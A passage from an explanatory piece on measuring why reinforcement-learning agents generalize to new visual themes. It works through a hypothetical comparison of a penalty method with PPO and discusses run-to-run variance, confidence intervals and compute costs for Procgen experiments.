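|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training levels completed, 200 layouts | 88% | 88% | 88% | 94% |
| New layouts in training themes, 200 layouts | 62% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
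| New layouts in held-out themes, 200 layouts | 42% | 66% | 43% | 48% |
| New layouts in training themes, 10,000 layouts | 84% | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| New layouts in held-out themes, 10,000 layouts | 62% | 83% | 62% | 68% |
| Divergence between two training themes | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Divergence between a training and a held-out theme | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Divergence when a chasm disappears | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

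A standard benchmark would report only the second row, where the penalty gains 6 points in every case. With 10,000 layouts, the gain in familiar themes shrinks to 1 point under both invariance and coverage, so adding layouts doesn't separate those two either. The held-out themes do. The researchers can subtract the penalty's gain in training themes from its gain in held-out themes:

$$C = \big(R_{\text{method}} - R_{\text{PPO}}\big)_{\text{held-out}} - \big(R_{\text{method}} - R_{\text{PPO}}\big)_{\text{training}}.$$

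With 200 layouts, $C$ is $24 - 6 = 18$ points if the gain comes from invariance, $1 - 6 = -5$ if it comes from coverage and $6 - 6 = 0$ if it comes from better optimization. With 10,000 layouts, the values are 20, −1 and 0, respectively. Performance on the training levels also distinguishes better optimization from the other two, because the penalty improves it only in that case.

Training agents on fewer themes would show where their invariance comes from. With one training theme, the levels alone give the agent no reason to ignore artwork, so any invariance must come from the penalty and its recoloured images. If the baseline catches up with the penalised agent on held-out themes as the researchers add training themes, it is learning the same invariance from the real variety in those themes.

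Actual results would probably show a mix of effects. A method could learn faster and also become partly invariant, which would give a positive $C$ and higher scores on the training levels. The theme-blind agent could then help separate the two parts of the gain, since it should keep any benefit from better optimization and lose the rest.

### Training runs, uncertainty and computing time

Two agents trained the same way can get very different scores, so the number of training runs matters more than the number of test episodes. Testing one agent on 10,000 levels gives a precise score for that agent but little information about how another agent trained the same way would score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games to see how misleading smaller experiments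 could be. The usual 95% confidence intervals were too narrow with three runs per game but about right with ten.

Those intervals come from a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the runs within each game and recalculates the overall score. It works with few runs because it combines many games, but Agarwal and colleagues warn that it is less useful for a single game. For the overall score, they recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the runs. When two methods' intervals overlap, they also advise calculating an interval for the difference between the methods.

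Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to Procgen results with ten runs per game. Several methods reported as improvements on an earlier one had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating it on a randomly chosen game. UCB-DrAC's chance of beating Prioritized Level Replay was 40% to 50%. An explanation of why one method generalizes better has little value if the improvement is this uncertain.

In the worked example, the method and the baseline in each pair of runs should use the same layouts and the same division of themes, and each new pair should use a different division. Each pair gives one value of $C$. If those values have a standard deviation of 8 points, ten pairs give a 95% interval of about ±5.7 points. That is narrow enough to distinguish the 18 points for invariance from zero, but not the −5 points for coverage. With 40 pairs, the interval shrinks to about ±2.6 points.

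An average can also hide the difference between runs that succeed and runs that fail. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and another standard algorithm 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the sets of scores were consistent with a normal distribution. On one task, 30% of PPO runs failed, and the range within one standard deviation of the mean didn't include those failures. They recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. With only ten runs, plotting every one is simpler. If six agents learn to ignore the theme and four don't, an average $C$ of 11 points describes none of them, and an interquartile mean might leave out most of the failures.

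The full example takes 240 training runs, ten for each of the 24 conditions. Cobbe and colleagues report that a Procgen run takes about 3 GPU-hours on the easy setting and 24 on the hard one. At those rates, one game would take 720 GPU-hours on the easy setting, or just under four days with eight GPUs. The hard setting would take 5,760 GPU-hours, or 30 days with eight GPUs, and each hard run also needs about 60 hours of CPU time. Keeping only the smallest and largest numbers of layouts and themes reduces the experiment to 80 runs and the easy version to 240 GPU-hours.

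Newer software makes this much faster. Cherepanov and colleagues report training at about 52,000 steps per second on one graphics processor, so a run of 25 million steps would take about 8 minutes and all 240 would take about 32 hours. The hardware, network and game are different from those of 2020. The benchmark's ready-made tests vary only appearance, so researchers would also need a way to control the number of layouts. The paired-level test requires no training if researchers have kept their agents. They only need to redraw the saved moments in other themes and run the network on them.
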